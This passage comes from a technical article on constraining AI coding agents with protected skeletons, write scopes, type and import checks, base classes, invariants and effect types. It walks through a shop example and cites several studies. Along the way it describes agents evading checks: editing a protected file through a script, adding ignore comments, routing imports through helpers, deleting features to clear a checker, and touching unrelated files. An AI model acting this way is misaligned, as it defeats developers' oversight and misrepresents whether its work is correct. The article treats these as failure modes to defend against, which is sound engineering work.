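# checks/signatures.py: connects the agent's code to the skeleton
from shop.refunds import refund
approved: RefundFunction = refund
```

The agent can now edit everything in `shop/refunds.py`, and a type checker will compare the result with the protected signature.

A write scope blocks direct edits to the skeleton, including those made with common shell commands that Claude Code recognises, but not indirect ones. If the agent writes and runs a Python script that changes `skeleton.py`, the deny rule doesn't apply. Blocking that requires a sandbox, where the operating system denies every process access to the file. A write scope also doesn't restrict what the agent writes in the files it may edit, so it wouldn't have prevented the monthly report that read dates from receipts.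 It takes a few lines of settings and causes some interruptions when the agent has a good reason to change a protected file.

Few projects appear to declare any such limits. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) surveyed 10,008 public GitHub repositories, which contained 6,145 agent configuration files. Only 31 of those files (0.5%) declared permissions, compared with 33% of the files that configure GitHub's automated builds. The 0.5% is rough because agent tools have no common format for permissions, six of the 37 declarations the survey's program detected were false positives, and the program may have missed others. Developers can also keep settings on their own machines, which the survey didn't cover. Even declared permissions aren't always enforced. In Madatha's June 2026 comparison, Codex and Windsurf did not enforce any permissions from their configuration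 files.

### Compilers and type checkers

If the agent adds a required `reason` parameter to `refund`, the type checker reports an error in `checks/signatures.py`, because the function no longer accepts just an order and an amount. The check takes seconds and needs no further rules. Its main drawback in Python is that somebody has to write the types.

If the agent writes `reason: str = ""` instead, the type checker accepts it, because calls with two arguments still work. The interface has then grown without the developer deciding to extend it. An agent can also silence an error with a comment that tells the type checker to ignore the line, so the build should reject new ignore comments.

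Types don't restrict imports, but compilers can enforce some module boundaries if the modules are separate packages. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) planted 31 defects, most of them violations of project rules, in changes to ten open-source projects. Nine free analysis tools, run without project-specific rules, together detected eight. The Rust compiler and its linter found six of those eight. Three of the six were forbidden dependencies that created a cycle between packages, which Rust does not allow. The tools missed the other 23 defects, mostly because they had not been given the projects' rules.

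### An architecture check, step by step

Suppose the shop's developer decides that feature modules, such as the one for reports, may not import the database package. They must get their data from `shop.orders`, so that the shop can change how it stores orders without rewriting every feature. This script checks the rule:

```python
import ast, pathlib, sys

failed = False
for file in pathlib.Path("shop/features").rglob("*.py"):
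    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(file.read_text())):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Import):
            names = [a.name for a in node.names]
        elif isinstance(node, ast.ImportFrom):
            names = [f"{node.module}.{a.name}" for a in node.names]
        else:
            continue
        if any((n + ".").startswith("shop.database.") for n in names):
            print(f"{file}:{node.lineno}: features may not import shop.database.")
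            print("Get the data from shop.orders, and keep the feature working.")
            failed = True
sys.exit(failed)
```

It reads every Python file in the features folder, lists the imports, and fails if one of them refers to the database package. Now the developer asks for a report of the total amount refunded, and the agent writes `shop/features/refund_report.py`:

```python
from shop.database import connect

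def total_refunded() -> int:
    rows = connect().execute("SELECT refunded FROM orders")
    return sum(cents for (cents,) in rows)
```

The function has a good signature and returns the right number, so the type checker and the tests pass. The architecture check fails with this message:

```text
shop/features/refund_report.py:1: features may not import shop.database.
Get the data from shop.orders, and keep the feature working.
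```

If the skeleton already has a function `all_orders`, the repair is short:

```python
from shop import orders

def total_refunded() -> int:
    return sum(order.refunded for order in orders.all_orders())
```

If `shop.orders` has no suitable function, the agent has to stop and ask, because adding one would change an interface.

The script misses the relative form `from ..database import connect` and imports that the program makes while running. The agent could also move the query to `shop/helpers.py`, outside the features folder, and import that. Reversing the rule closes this last gap by allowing only `shop.orders` to import `shop.database` and having the script search the whole shop for violations. But a feature that receives a database connection as an argument would still pass, much like the services in Canedo's experiment that received each other at startup.

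Professional checkers handle more forms of import, but they make mistakes too. The checker in the *Map* study covered eleven language families. In a sample of 40 rules that it had found intact, it had missed violations of five. Human reviewers confirmed only 33 of the 51 rules that it reported as already broken when they were written. The other reports were often wrong because the checker didn't know about an exception. Only about half of the sentences that stated an import rule could be turned into checks. Some of the rest named parts of the program that didn't correspond to any folder.

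For new code, a check like this takes perhaps an hour to write and almost no time to run. In the project with 107 forbidden imports, it would fail on every run unless the developer recorded the existing violations in a list and let the check reject only new ones. The list would also show the agent that the old imports are not examples to follow.

### Whether agents repair what a checker reports

Sharma's system, ContextCov, uses a language model to turn an instruction file into executable checks. Some intercept forbidden commands before they run, some search the code for forbidden patterns, and others examine imports and file locations. ContextCov generated 788 checks from the 12 projects' files. When a check fails, the agent receives the rule and the location of the violation and can try again, for up to five rounds.

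With this feedback, 88.3% of the 300 patches ended without a violation, compared with 67.0% when the agent had only the instruction file. The remaining violations all concerned patterns within the source code, not architecture or commands. The agent also resolved slightly more of the issues, 57.3% compared with 53.0%. The average task took 422 seconds instead of 328.

The 88.3% is inflated, because the same checks provided the feedback and did the scoring. The checks also raise false alarms, since people who examined a sample of the violations reported in the projects' existing code agreed with 83% of them. Sharma also had a second model, Claude Opus 4.5, criticise each patch in ordinary language, and reports that only 50.3% of those patches were free of violations. That figure is doubtful because the paper gives identical numbers for the critic's own verdict on the same patches, down to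 the average number of violations. One set may be a copy of the other.

Wynter compared models of different sizes. Each of 25 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) added a small feature and contained one to three of the planted defects. Claude Code tried to repair each pull request five times on its own, after being told to review the change against the project's conventions. It tried another five times with findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker, that showed where each violation was and what the repair should achieve. A repair counted only if the code compiled and kept the feature.

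| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with findings | Feature removed alone | Feature removed with findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 13 of 125 | 7 of 125 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 31 of 125 | 2 of 125 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 44 of 125 | 0 of 125 |

On its own, the largest model was no better than the medium one at finding and repairing violations. For architecture rules, it helped a lot to give the models findings that showed where the problem was. Alone, Haiku repaired 5 of 45 runs, Sonnet 19 and Fable 13. With findings, they repaired 35, 41 and 45, though these counts didn't require the code to compile. Even a small model could usually fix a problem once it knew where to look. Sonnet with findings cost $0.17 per change, while Fable alone cost $0.91 and repaired half as many.

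An agent can easily satisfy a checker by deleting the feature. In the shop, removing `refund_report.py` would clear the database message just as the repair does. CodeAssure reports deleted files as a separate violation, and when Wynter turned that check off, Fable removed the feature in 17 runs instead of none. The check covers only files, though, and in 21 repairs of Python code, across all the workflows, the agent kept the file but removed the behaviour the change had added. A local test of `total_refunded` would catch both kinds of deletion.

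An incomplete finding can also mislead an agent. In one pull request, four calls to a function lacked a newly required argument, but the checker reported only one. Without the finding, Haiku repaired all four calls in each of its five attempts. When given the finding, it fixed only the reported call in four out of five attempts.

Wynter is affiliated with the company that makes CodeAssure, and the checker already had rules of the types planted in the experiment. The agents working alone had to discover many of the rules from the code, and they had only one session, while the others could have two. The experiment therefore shows the value of telling an agent what is wrong and where, but not how much a checker adds when the agent already has a complete skeleton.

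### Human approval and a read-only repository

Some changes to a skeleton pass every automatic test but are still bad decisions. For example, adding an optional `reason` to `refund` may be sensible, or the reason may belong in a separate record. To make sure a person decides, the developer can replace the "deny" rule for `skeleton.py` with an "ask" rule, or configure the shared repository to require a named person's approval before a change to that file is merged.

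If the agent asks for approval during the session, it has to wait until somebody answers. If it asks at the end, it can keep working, but a refusal means changing all the code that depends on the new interface. The reviewer can miss problems in either case, and files outside the rule aren't covered. Approval also takes time, which is a reason to keep the protected files few and short.

The strongest protection is to keep the skeleton in a separate repository that the agent can read but not change. The shop installs the skeleton as a package pinned to a fixed version, and the agent's login has no permission to publish a new version. Even a script that gets around the write scope can't alter the official copy.

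The agent can still alter its local copy of the package, or create a second `Order` type and use that instead. The final build therefore has to run on a clean machine, with the original package and checks that the agent can't edit. `pyproject.toml` needs protection too because it sets the version number, so the settings above require approval before the agent changes it.

With a separate repository, every change to the skeleton requires a new release and then an update to the shop. That is reasonable when several teams depend on the same interfaces. For one developer whose design still changes every day, a protected file and a clean build provide most of the benefit with much less work.

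### Checking the components separately

The protections so far keep the agent's code within the structure, but the bodies can still be wrong. A skeleton makes it possible to check each body against its contract as soon as the agent writes it. Proposition 3.1 from Golatkar and colleagues shows how much work this can save. Suppose a program has *k* components, and the agent writes component *i* correctly with probability αᵢ. A perfect check rejects every wrong attempt, and the agent starts again. If it has to rewrite the whole program whenever anything is wrong, the expected number of whole-program attempts is

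1/α₁ × 1/α₂ × … × 1/αₖ.

If it rewrites only the component that failed, the expected number of component attempts is

1/α₁ + 1/α₂ + … + 1/αₖ.

If an agent gets each of ten components right half the time, it needs an average of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts when it writes the whole program at once, or 10 × 2 = 20 attempts when it writes one component at a time. Each whole-program attempt contains ten bodies, so the agent writes an average of 10,240 bodies instead of 20.

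The practical difference is smaller, because a developer would keep the nine good bodies if only the tenth were wrong. But the developer has to know which one failed, and a failed end-to-end test often doesn't show that.

A perfect check is also rare, and the skeleton experiments relied on models as judges. Proposition 3.2 covers judges that accept every correct body but also some wrong ones. If the judge accepts a wrong body with probability ε, the probability that an accepted body is correct is

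α / (α + (1 − α) × ε).

Suppose the agent writes 100 bodies, 80 of them correct, and the judge accepts all the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 84 bodies, of which 80, or about 95%, are correct. For ten components, the probability that all are correct is 0.952¹⁰, or about 61%. Without a judge it would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the judge had the same 20% error rate but could accept or reject only the whole program, an accepted program would be correct about 38% of the time.

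The judge's approval is least reliable for the functions the agent most often gets wrong. If the agent gets a difficult function right only 20% of the time, a body that the same judge approves has about a 56% chance of being correct. For such a function, the developer's own tests are a better safeguard than another model's approval.

Part of the judge's error rate can come from the contract. Even a perfect judge would have accepted the `lend` body that never updated the loan count, because the contract didn't mention it. If contracts of this kind let through one wrong body in ten, ten components would have only a 78% chance of all being correct, even with a perfect judge. A more precise contract can raise that chance, but using a better model as the judge can't.

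Both propositions assume that the components succeed or fail independently, and that the program is correct if every component meets its contract. The shop's refunds violate the second assumption, because a badly timed crash can leave the shop's records not matching the money even if the `refund` function and the payments module both meet their contracts.

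## Controlling behaviour that runs across many functions

The shop's customers also want to cancel orders. The developer adds a `customer_id` and a `status` to the `Order` type and writes another stub:

```python
@dataclass
class Customer:
    id: str
    email: str
    address: str

def cancel_order(order_id: str, customer: Customer) -> Order:
    """Cancel an order and give the customer their money back."""
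    raise NotImplementedError
```

The agent replaces the last line with this:

```python
    with database.transaction():
        order = orders.load(order_id)
        refund(order, order.paid - order.refunded)
        order.status = "cancelled"
        orders.save(order)
        email.send(customer.email, f"Order {order.id} is cancelled.")
        log.info("cancelled %s for %s", order, customer)
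    return order
```

The `with` line makes the whole block a transaction, so the database keeps either all of the block's changes or none. The body has the right types and calls only modules it is allowed to use. In a demonstration, it cancels the order, refunds the payment and notifies the customer.

### What the signature leaves open

The body never compares `order.customer_id` with `customer.id`, so anyone with an account can cancel a stranger's order by guessing its number. The stranger gets the money back, but the email goes to the person who guessed.

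The code also sends the email too early. The database commits the cancellation only at the end of the block, and if the commit fails, the order becomes active again. The warehouse then ships it, even though the customer has an email saying it was cancelled. The customer has also been refunded, with no record of the refund on the order, as after a crash inside `refund`.

Finally, Python prints a dataclass with all its fields, so the log line shows the customer's email and home address to anyone who can read the logs.

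The signature permits all of this because it describes only the function's inputs and output. It doesn't show *side effects*, which are everything a function does besides returning a value. For example, `cancel_order` could email every customer without any change to its signature.

Shared state can be hidden too. `orders.save` writes to whichever transaction is open, so the same call saves permanently in one place and provisionally in another. The agent also decides the order of calls and how to handle errors. For example, if nobody has paid for an order yet, the amount to refund is zero, `refund` rejects zero with an error, and the customer can't cancel. The signature also doesn't determine what happens when a request arrives twice. If a customer double-clicks, two cancellations can both load the order before either saves it, and both send the money.

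Agents rarely break public signatures. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of how often coding agents overstep boundaries, such violations stayed below 5% almost everywhere, but agents modified unrelated files in as many as 21.5% of runs on file-management tasks. If agents treat hand-written skeletons the same way, most of the remaining risk is in what signatures don't cover.

### Why correct parts can make a wrong whole

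The sum of local and end-to-end tests that helped to decide the size of modules comes from Theorem 2.4 by Golatkar and colleagues. In full, it is

*N*₀(*S*) = min [ *N*₁(*G*₁) + … + *N*ₖ(*G*ₖ) + *J*(*G*₁, …, *G*ₖ) ].

*N*₀(*S*) is the total for a program with skeleton *S*. For each component *i*, the user allows a set *G*ᵢ of versions, chosen to make the total as small as possible. The local tests exclude all other versions. The *compatibility term*, *J*, counts the end-to-end tests that exclude bad combinations of allowed versions.

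*J* is zero only if correct parts always make a correct whole. In symbols, with *H*ₛ for all programs that have the skeleton and *G* for the acceptable ones, the condition is

*H*ₛ ∩ (*G*₁ × … × *G*ₖ) ⊆ *G*.

In any successful test suite, the local tests leave some set of versions of each component, and the end-to-end tests must rule out every bad combination of those versions. No suite can therefore be smaller than the formula's minimum, and combining the smallest sufficient sets of local and end-to-end tests achieves it.

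Suppose six places in the shop, such as the website, the phone app and the returns page, can call `cancel_order` on a customer's behalf. For simplicity, assume that each caller, and `cancel_order` itself, either checks correctly who owns the order or doesn't check at all. The shop is safe if `cancel_order` checks or if all six callers do. If the skeleton doesn't assign the check, each function looks reasonable by itself with or without it, because a caller can leave the check to `cancel_order` and `cancel_order` can rely on its callers. The user then needs six end-to-end tests, one for each route, because the check may be missing from only one of them. If the skeleton makes `cancel_order` responsible, one local test is enough and *J* is zero.

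Cross-cutting flows end up in *J* because each part works correctly on its own. The email function sends what it should, and the transaction correctly discards changes after an error. A local test of `cancel_order` would probably use a fake mail server and a database that never fails, so it would pass. The bug appears only when a real email goes out and the database then fails.

For some of these faults, no finite set of tests is enough, and the proof treats the number of tests needed as infinite. An end-to-end test that checks only the shop's responses can't detect an address in the log, however many orders it cancels. The tester has to make the test check the log too.

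To bring *J* to zero, a contract for `cancel_order` would have to cover who may call it, what it may send and when, what it may log, and what must be true after a crash. Few developers will write all that for every function. The practical alternative is to settle each question once, in a place that all the functions have to use.

### What agents leave out in practice

Shuvo and colleagues had required isolation between projects before they started, but their generated code didn't filter database queries by project. They had also required slow jobs to run in the background, but the first versions made users wait for them. To find gaps in the isolation, they created several organisations, tried to reach one's data from another through the interface and the web routes, and read the queries. They list "isolation auditing" among the tasks that took more effort than before. They gave their constraints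 in prompts rather than in a skeleton, and their report doesn't count faults or hours, so we can't tell from it how much of this auditing better signatures would have saved.

*Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,550 pull requests by agents with 3,276 by people in 81 open-source projects. In 58.4% of the projects where anyone changed logging, agents changed it in a smaller share of their pull requests than people did. When agents logged, their messages were about as long as people's and mostly appeared in similar places.

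Asking agents for logs didn't reliably help. The study's headline figure, that agents ignored 67% of logging requests, is based on only 15 pull requests where the linked issue asked for logging. Standing instruction files did worse, with only 3 of 36 pull requests following an instruction to add logs. That may be partly because a general logging rule doesn't apply to every change, and the agent may not always have received the file.

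People made 72.5% of the later corrections to agents' logging statements, compared with 99.5% in pull requests written by people. Agents and other bots made the rest. Ouatiti and colleagues call the people who fix agents' logging "silent janitors". Reviewers mentioned logging in only about 2% of pull requests in either group, so whoever fixed it usually did so without comment.

The agents in the study ran on older models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and current ones may follow such requests better. The study also didn't examine whether the logs contained private data. Still, it suggests that a sentence in an instruction file is a weak way to control behaviour that runs across many functions.

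### A base class that owns the flow

The developer can write the control flow and leave one step for the agent to write. InfoQ's *Working with Code Assistants* calls this a *skeleton architecture*. It uses a *base class* (a class that others extend) whose `run()` method handles logging, errors and authentication in a fixed order. At one point, `run()` calls a method that the agent writes. Programmers have long called this the Template Method pattern.

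The article comes from a developer who used Claude Code to build software for connected devices. Several algorithms on each device process images, and each is a class that extends `BaseTask`. Shortened, it looks like this:

```python
class BaseTask(ABC):
    def is_ready(self) -> bool:
        if not self.inputs:
            return True
        has_input = any(b.has_data() for b in self.inputs)
        has_space = all(b.can_accept() for b in self.outputs)
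        return has_input and has_space

    @abstractmethod
    def process(self) -> None: ...
```

The agent writes only `process`. The base class decides when a task is ready, which is when some input has arrived and every output has room, and other hand-written classes pass the images around and schedule the work. This sample controls scheduling but not the authentication and logging in the article's description, and it has no `run()` method. For the shop, the full version could look like this:

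```python
class OrderAction(ABC):
    @final
    def run(self, order_id: str, customer: Customer) -> None:
        with database.transaction():
            order = orders.load_and_lock(order_id)
            if order.customer_id != customer.id:
                raise NotAllowed(order_id)
            jobs = self.execute(order)
            orders.save(order)
            outbox.save(jobs)
        log.info("%s: order %s", type(self).__name__, order_id)

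    @abstractmethod
    def execute(self, order: Order) -> list[Job]: ...
```

To cancel an order, the agent's `execute` changes the status and returns a list of jobs to do later, such as sending the refund and the email. The shop stores these jobs in the *outbox*, a table in the same database as the orders, so it can save the order and the jobs together or not at all. A separate process then carries out the jobs. If that process crashes after sending a refund but before recording it, it will send the refund again, so each refund needs a number that lets the payment company recognise a repeat. The lock makes a second click wait for the first, but `execute` still has to check whether the order is already cancelled.

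The ownership check now applies to every action that extends the class, and the log line contains no private data. The existing `refund` function has to change too, because it sends money immediately.

InfoQ goes too far, at least in Python, when it argues that the AI "physically cannot" forget to log an error or bypass a security check because it never controls the workflow. `@final` only makes a type checker report an error when a subclass replaces `run`. The agent can still call `email.send` or write to the log from inside `execute`, or write an ordinary function that doesn't use the class. An import check can prevent some of this, for example by allowing only the outbox's process to import `email`.

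A fixed flow also handles special cases poorly. A support worker may need to cancel a customer's order, and a nightly job that cancels unpaid orders has no customer. If the developer adds an option to `run` for each case, the method becomes hard to read and no longer makes the flow obvious. InfoQ responds to complaints about rigidity by arguing that a person should decide on any change to the flow. That is reasonable for authorization, but two or three base classes for different kinds of action will probably be easier to maintain over time than one with many options.

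The same project has a stricter safeguard for data that passes between the device, the web interface and the server. Without it, Claude kept changing the format in one part but not the others. Hand-written code now checks each message against a shared description of the format and shuts the program down if they don't match. This makes inconsistencies hard to miss during development. In the shop, though, one malformed request from outside could stop all sales, so it would be better to reject the request and raise an alarm.

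### Rules between independent modules

Meng and Jackson (2025), in *What You See Is What It Does*, take the flow out of the modules altogether. Each module, which they call a *concept*, serves one purpose, such as passwords, upvotes or notifications. It has its own data and never calls another concept or reads its data. Separate rules called *synchronizations* connect them. Each rule has a "when" part, an optional "where" part with conditions, and a "then" part. In simplified notation, the rules for cancelling an order could be:

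```text
when   a customer asks to cancel an order
where  the order belongs to the customer and hasn't shipped
then   Orders.cancel(order)

when   Orders.cancel(order) succeeds
where  the customer is still owed money for the order
then   Payments.send_back(order, amount owed)

when   Orders.cancel(order) succeeds
then   Notifications.send(customer, "cancelled")
```

The ownership check is now a condition in a three-line rule, where a developer can see it without opening a function body. Jackson explains on his website, Essence of Software, that a developer can write a rule from the concepts' specifications without reading their code.

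In an earlier version of the scheme, all the actions that followed from a request formed one transaction, which made notifications awkward because they had to wait until it was complete. Meng and Jackson dropped the shared transaction and now treat a failed action as another event that a rule can respond to. The email no longer goes out before the cancellation succeeds, but if the payment fails, the order stays cancelled unless someone has thought to add a rule that deals with it.

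*modular & legible software for AI (& human) coders* (Jackson, 2026) uses a restaurant example to show what the rules replace. In the conventional version, the `reserve` function also looks up a free table and calls another module to mark it as taken. Someone who reads only the call to `reserve` sees neither step. In Jackson's version, `reserve` just records who has which slot, and a rule lists both actions.

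Meng and Jackson first built the server for a blogging site by hand in this style and then had a language model generate a second version. The model was given one concept at a time and got nearly all of them right on the first attempt. The rules took several rounds to get right. The benchmark's test suite exposed some missing rules, but it didn't test whether only a comment's author could delete it. Meng and Jackson found that gap with their own informal tests. It is the same fault as in `cancel_order`, and the server could have passed every supplied test without anyone noticing it.

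Jackson attributes the difference to familiarity. Models are trained on many password modules, but the rules are specific to each application. This suggests having the developer write the rules and the agent write the concepts, although the case study didn't test that.

The rules make errors easier to trace. In the blogging site, a person who tried to register with an unacceptable password couldn't then register with a good one. The system records which rule caused each action, so the researchers could start from the failed request and collect only the rules involved. Given those rules, a model identified the cause, which was that the system created the user before it checked the password. The model's fix added rules to check the password first and to respond if the check failed, and changed the registration rule to wait for that check. The rules for profiles and logins didn't change.

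The conditions for one sequence of actions are spread over many small rules. Meng and Jackson admit that this makes the whole sequence harder to understand at a glance. The three rules for cancelling an order are easy to follow, but with fifty rules a developer may need the recorded traces to find out what a request does. The researchers found that the few conventional versions of the site they examined often broke their own layering rules, but they haven't compared the approaches systematically. Jackson taught the method to a class of 75 students, but his slides don't include any results.

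### Invariants that list their participants

Rewriting a shop around rules or base classes is a large step. A cheaper one is to write the cross-cutting requirements as global invariants and name the functions that must keep each of them, as in the file that Golatkar and colleagues use for `booklend`:

```text
I1  Only the customer who placed an order may cancel or change it.
    Participants: cancel_order, change_address, merge_orders
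I2  No money or message leaves before the database has saved
    the change that caused it.
    Participants: cancel_order, refund, email.send, payments.send_back
I3  Logs refer to customers and orders by number only.
    Participants: every function that writes to the log
```

Signatures are least useful for controlling behaviour that runs across many functions. As in `booklend`, each function's description should refer to its invariants so that the agent finds them. The list of invariants also helps people, since a developer who wants to let family members cancel each other's orders can see from I1 which functions to examine.

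I2 concerns the order in which things happen, whereas the rule about library books concerns the data at the moment a public method returns. `cancel_order` can therefore return with correct data and still break I2. A test for I2 has to interrupt the function or record its calls.

The lists need upkeep. If an agent adds a function that splits an order in two and nobody adds it to I1, the list will mislead readers, who will assume it is complete. The entry for I3 is hardly a list. Invariants improved the pass rates in the skeleton experiments, but they are still text that an agent can overlook.

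### One rule applied at many points

An *aspect* is a piece of code that runs before, after or around many functions, so the developer can write a rule such as the ownership check once. In Python, a *decorator*, a marker above the function, can do this:

```python
@owner_only
@log_by_number
def cancel_order(order_id: str, customer: Customer) -> Order: ...
```

*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) examined ZeroClaw, an open-source Rust framework for AI agents that lacks such a mechanism. Its latest version had 200 files and about 136,000 lines. Rate-limiting code appeared in 29 files and had three independent implementations with different error messages. The framework also checked file paths in three ways, so a security fix to one could miss the others. Although it had a standard component for reporting events, 68 files bypassed it and wrote to the log directly.

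These proportions barely changed for most concerns as the project grew from 91 files to 200. Rate limiting, for example, appeared in 15% or 16% of the files throughout. New modules apparently repeated the patterns of old ones, just as agents in the experiments extended whatever structure they found. Yu doesn't say whether agents wrote ZeroClaw, but its code more than tripled in seven days, so they probably wrote much of it.

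The file counts overstate the problem somewhat. Yu searched for typical words and calls, such as `auth` or `warn!`, so the counts include files that correctly use a shared security module as well as files that invent their own checks. The three rate limiters are better evidence, because at least one of them is redundant.

In a reconstruction with eight functions, Yu replaced about 195 lines of rate-limiting code with eight one-line markers. The eight lines don't include the aspect, which came from an existing library. Even so, a later change to the rate-limiting policy would affect one implementation instead of three.

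An aspect runs before or after a function's body, so one placed on `cancel_order` can't move the email out of the middle of that body. The developer could instead place one on `email.send` to hold every message until the current transaction has finished. That would fix `cancel_order` and any other function with the same fault. But then `email.send(...)` wouldn't send the email immediately, and nothing in `cancel_order` would show the delay.

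In *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object to aspects because agents can't see them in the code they are reading. In their hypothetical scenario, an agent adds a security check as an aspect, and the check slows the system down. Later agents don't see the check, so they blame the hardware and add patches to work around a fault that doesn't exist. An agent that searches the repository might well find the aspect. The risk is greatest when the aspect selects its targets by a pattern, such as every function whose name starts with `cancel_`, because nothing in those functions' code then shows that the aspect applies. A decorator is visible on the function it applies to, and a simple check can require one on every function that changes an order.

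Their sequence also matters. Yu recommends putting authorization before anything that uses resources, and logging and auditing last. Taken literally, this sequence would leave rejected attempts out of the log, but a shop would probably want a record of someone trying hundreds of order numbers.

### Side effects in the types

Some languages can include side effects in a function's type, so that the compiler checks them. AILANG, a language designed with AI models in mind, requires every function to declare its effects, according to AILANG's *Effect System*. In a similar notation, the stub could be:

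```text
cancelOrder(id: string, customer: Customer) -> Order ! {Database, Payments}
```

The list in braces doesn't include email, so the compiler would reject the agent's body. The developer would have to decide where the email belongs.

Most of the recent work concerns programs that an agent writes and runs immediately to carry out a task, rather than code that a team maintains. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, let a model fill a gap in a running Scala program, and the compiler checks the new code before any of it runs. They point out that ordinary types determine an action's shape but not which effects it may have or which data it may use. Scala's experimental *capture checking* adds these limits by tracking *capabilities*, which are values that code must hold to use a file, a network connection or another resource. With a capable model, LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 benchmark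 tasks, about the same as a conventional agent, so the additional checks didn't appear to lower the success rate much.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses capabilities to protect private data. The data goes in a wrapper called `Classified`, and code can process it only with a *pure* function, one without side effects. The result stays in the wrapper. The compiler rejects a function that writes the data to a file, because that function isn't pure. If the shop wrapped its customers' emails and addresses this way, the agent could still sort customers by city but couldn't put their addresses in the log. In the paper's experiments, agents wrote code under these restrictions with no significant loss in performance. Odersky created Scala and his group develops these features, so an independent test on an ordinary business application would be useful.

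To prevent code from sending emails during a transaction, the developer could forbid a whole group of effects in the transaction block. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) adds this to Scala by sorting capabilities into kinds, so that a type can exclude one kind and allow the rest. Its method suits a rule such as "nothing in a transaction may contact the outside world", though the paper isn't about agents. Such types don't usually control the order of permitted actions. *ETAS* (2026), a language for building agent systems, has separate specifications for which operations a program may request and in what order.

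No list of effects would catch the missing ownership check, because a function that may read the database can read anybody's order. A different use of types does. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), an agent may add entries to a bibliography only if they came from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The entries have a special type, and only the approved operations can create a value of that type. The shop can do the same in its skeleton:

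```python
def find_own_order(order_id: str, customer: Customer) -> OwnOrder: ...
def cancel_order(order: OwnOrder) -> Order: ...
```

If only `find_own_order` can create an `OwnOrder`, nobody can call `cancel_order` without the check. Python can't stop an agent from creating one elsewhere, but a short script can search for that. This remedy for the missing check probably gives the most protection for the least work.

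The more specific such signatures are, the more a developer learns from them. In *Type signatures as the human-AI contract*, a Scala developer describes a year in which agents wrote over 90% of the implementation code and people mainly reviewed the signatures. The return type in the example starts with `IO[Either[AppError, ...`, so a reader can see that the function has side effects and may return an error. But the faulty `cancel_order` and a correct one could both have that type, since `IO` covers emails, payments and log entries.

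### Testing the flow itself

A search found no study that measures how well developers control cross-cutting flows when they write a skeleton by hand and an agent fills it in. The experiments by Golatkar and colleagues come closest because their specifications included global invariants, but the experiments didn't measure whether the code satisfied those invariants. The claim that a hand-written skeleton controls these flows therefore rests on arguments and individual projects.

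Developers can still test their own program. For `cancel_order`, four tests would cover most of what went wrong:

- Log in as one customer and try to cancel another's order through every route that leads to the function.
- Make the database reject the final save, and check that no money or email has left.
- Give a test customer an address that appears nowhere else, cancel an order, and search the logs for it.
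- Send the same cancellation twice at the same moment and count the payments.

The developer can write these tests before the agent starts, because they don't depend on whether a base class, a rule or a type controls the flow. The second test needs a database that can be made to fail, which takes some work to set up, but without that test the early email will go unnoticed until a real failure.

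## Reviewing the agent's code and still understanding the system

When one of the tests for `cancel_order` fails, it shows that money left too early, but somebody still has to decide which repair would fit the rest of the shop's code. Programmers have usually learned enough to make such decisions by writing the code, and a developer who leaves the function bodies to an agent gives up much of that practice.

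### What the author of a structure knows

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur described this knowledge in his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building*. He held that a program exists less in its text than in a *theory* in its programmers' heads. By theory he meant the ability to explain how the program relates to the part of the world it deals with and why each part of the program is the way it is, and to see how a new requirement fits in with what already exists.

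Naur's main example was a compiler that one group had written and a second group wanted to extend. The second group had the complete source text, extensive documentation and the first group's advice, but it often proposed patches that ignored facilities already built into the compiler's structure. The first group spotted these cases at once and found simple solutions within the structure. Years later, other programmers had extended the compiler without that guidance, and their additions had made the original structure largely ineffective. Naur concluded that a program dies when the people who hold its theory disperse, and that documentation alone can't revive it.

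An agent starting a new session is in much the same position as the second group, because it has the text and the documents but took no part in the decisions. If Naur was right, somebody else has to hold the theory, and a developer who writes the skeleton holds part of it. That developer can explain why an order in the shop keeps a running total of refunds, why only one module may send money back, and where a rule about family members' orders belongs.

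The same developer may not know why `refund` rejects an excessive amount, what happens if the program crashes after the payment, or that a monthly report reads dates from receipts. Writing the structure therefore helps the developer remember what the parts are for and how they should fit together, but not how each part works or what hidden dependencies it has.

Naur's argument also implies a limit on what a skeleton can do for a team. If documents can't pass on a theory, neither can a file of types and stubs. A colleague who inherits the shop gets the decisions without most of the reasons, so the skeleton mainly helps the person who made the decisions, for as long as that person remembers the reasons. Naur based his argument on two cases and his own experience. Several researchers have measured whether people understand less of a program when a model writes it.

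### Experiments on understanding

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports the most direct test. Its 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one Java method alone and another with a chat model, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three methods, such as a number that was off by one, and asked the participants, who did not know this test was coming, to find them.

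| | Own code | Code made with the model | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

Participants understood the code they had made with the model less well than their own, but much better than a stranger's. The model also saved them about ten minutes of programming per task and added half a minute to the search, which is a worthwhile trade for a single method. But they searched on the same day they wrote the code, and several expected the gap to grow with the size of the program. About half of them rated their understanding of both methods equally, so people may not notice the difference.

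The researchers fixed the interface by supplying every method's signature, so the gap appeared inside the method bodies. We would expect this from Naur's argument when a developer delegates the bodies. The experiment can't show whether writing the signatures would have helped participants, because none of them wrote any.

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent that edited their code, which resembles today's practice. The others had a chatbot that offered only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained. They did not score much lower on questions about how the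 site would behave if a given snippet changed. Those questions come closest to testing foresight, but the students could see the snippet, whereas a developer planning a change has to know which code to look at.

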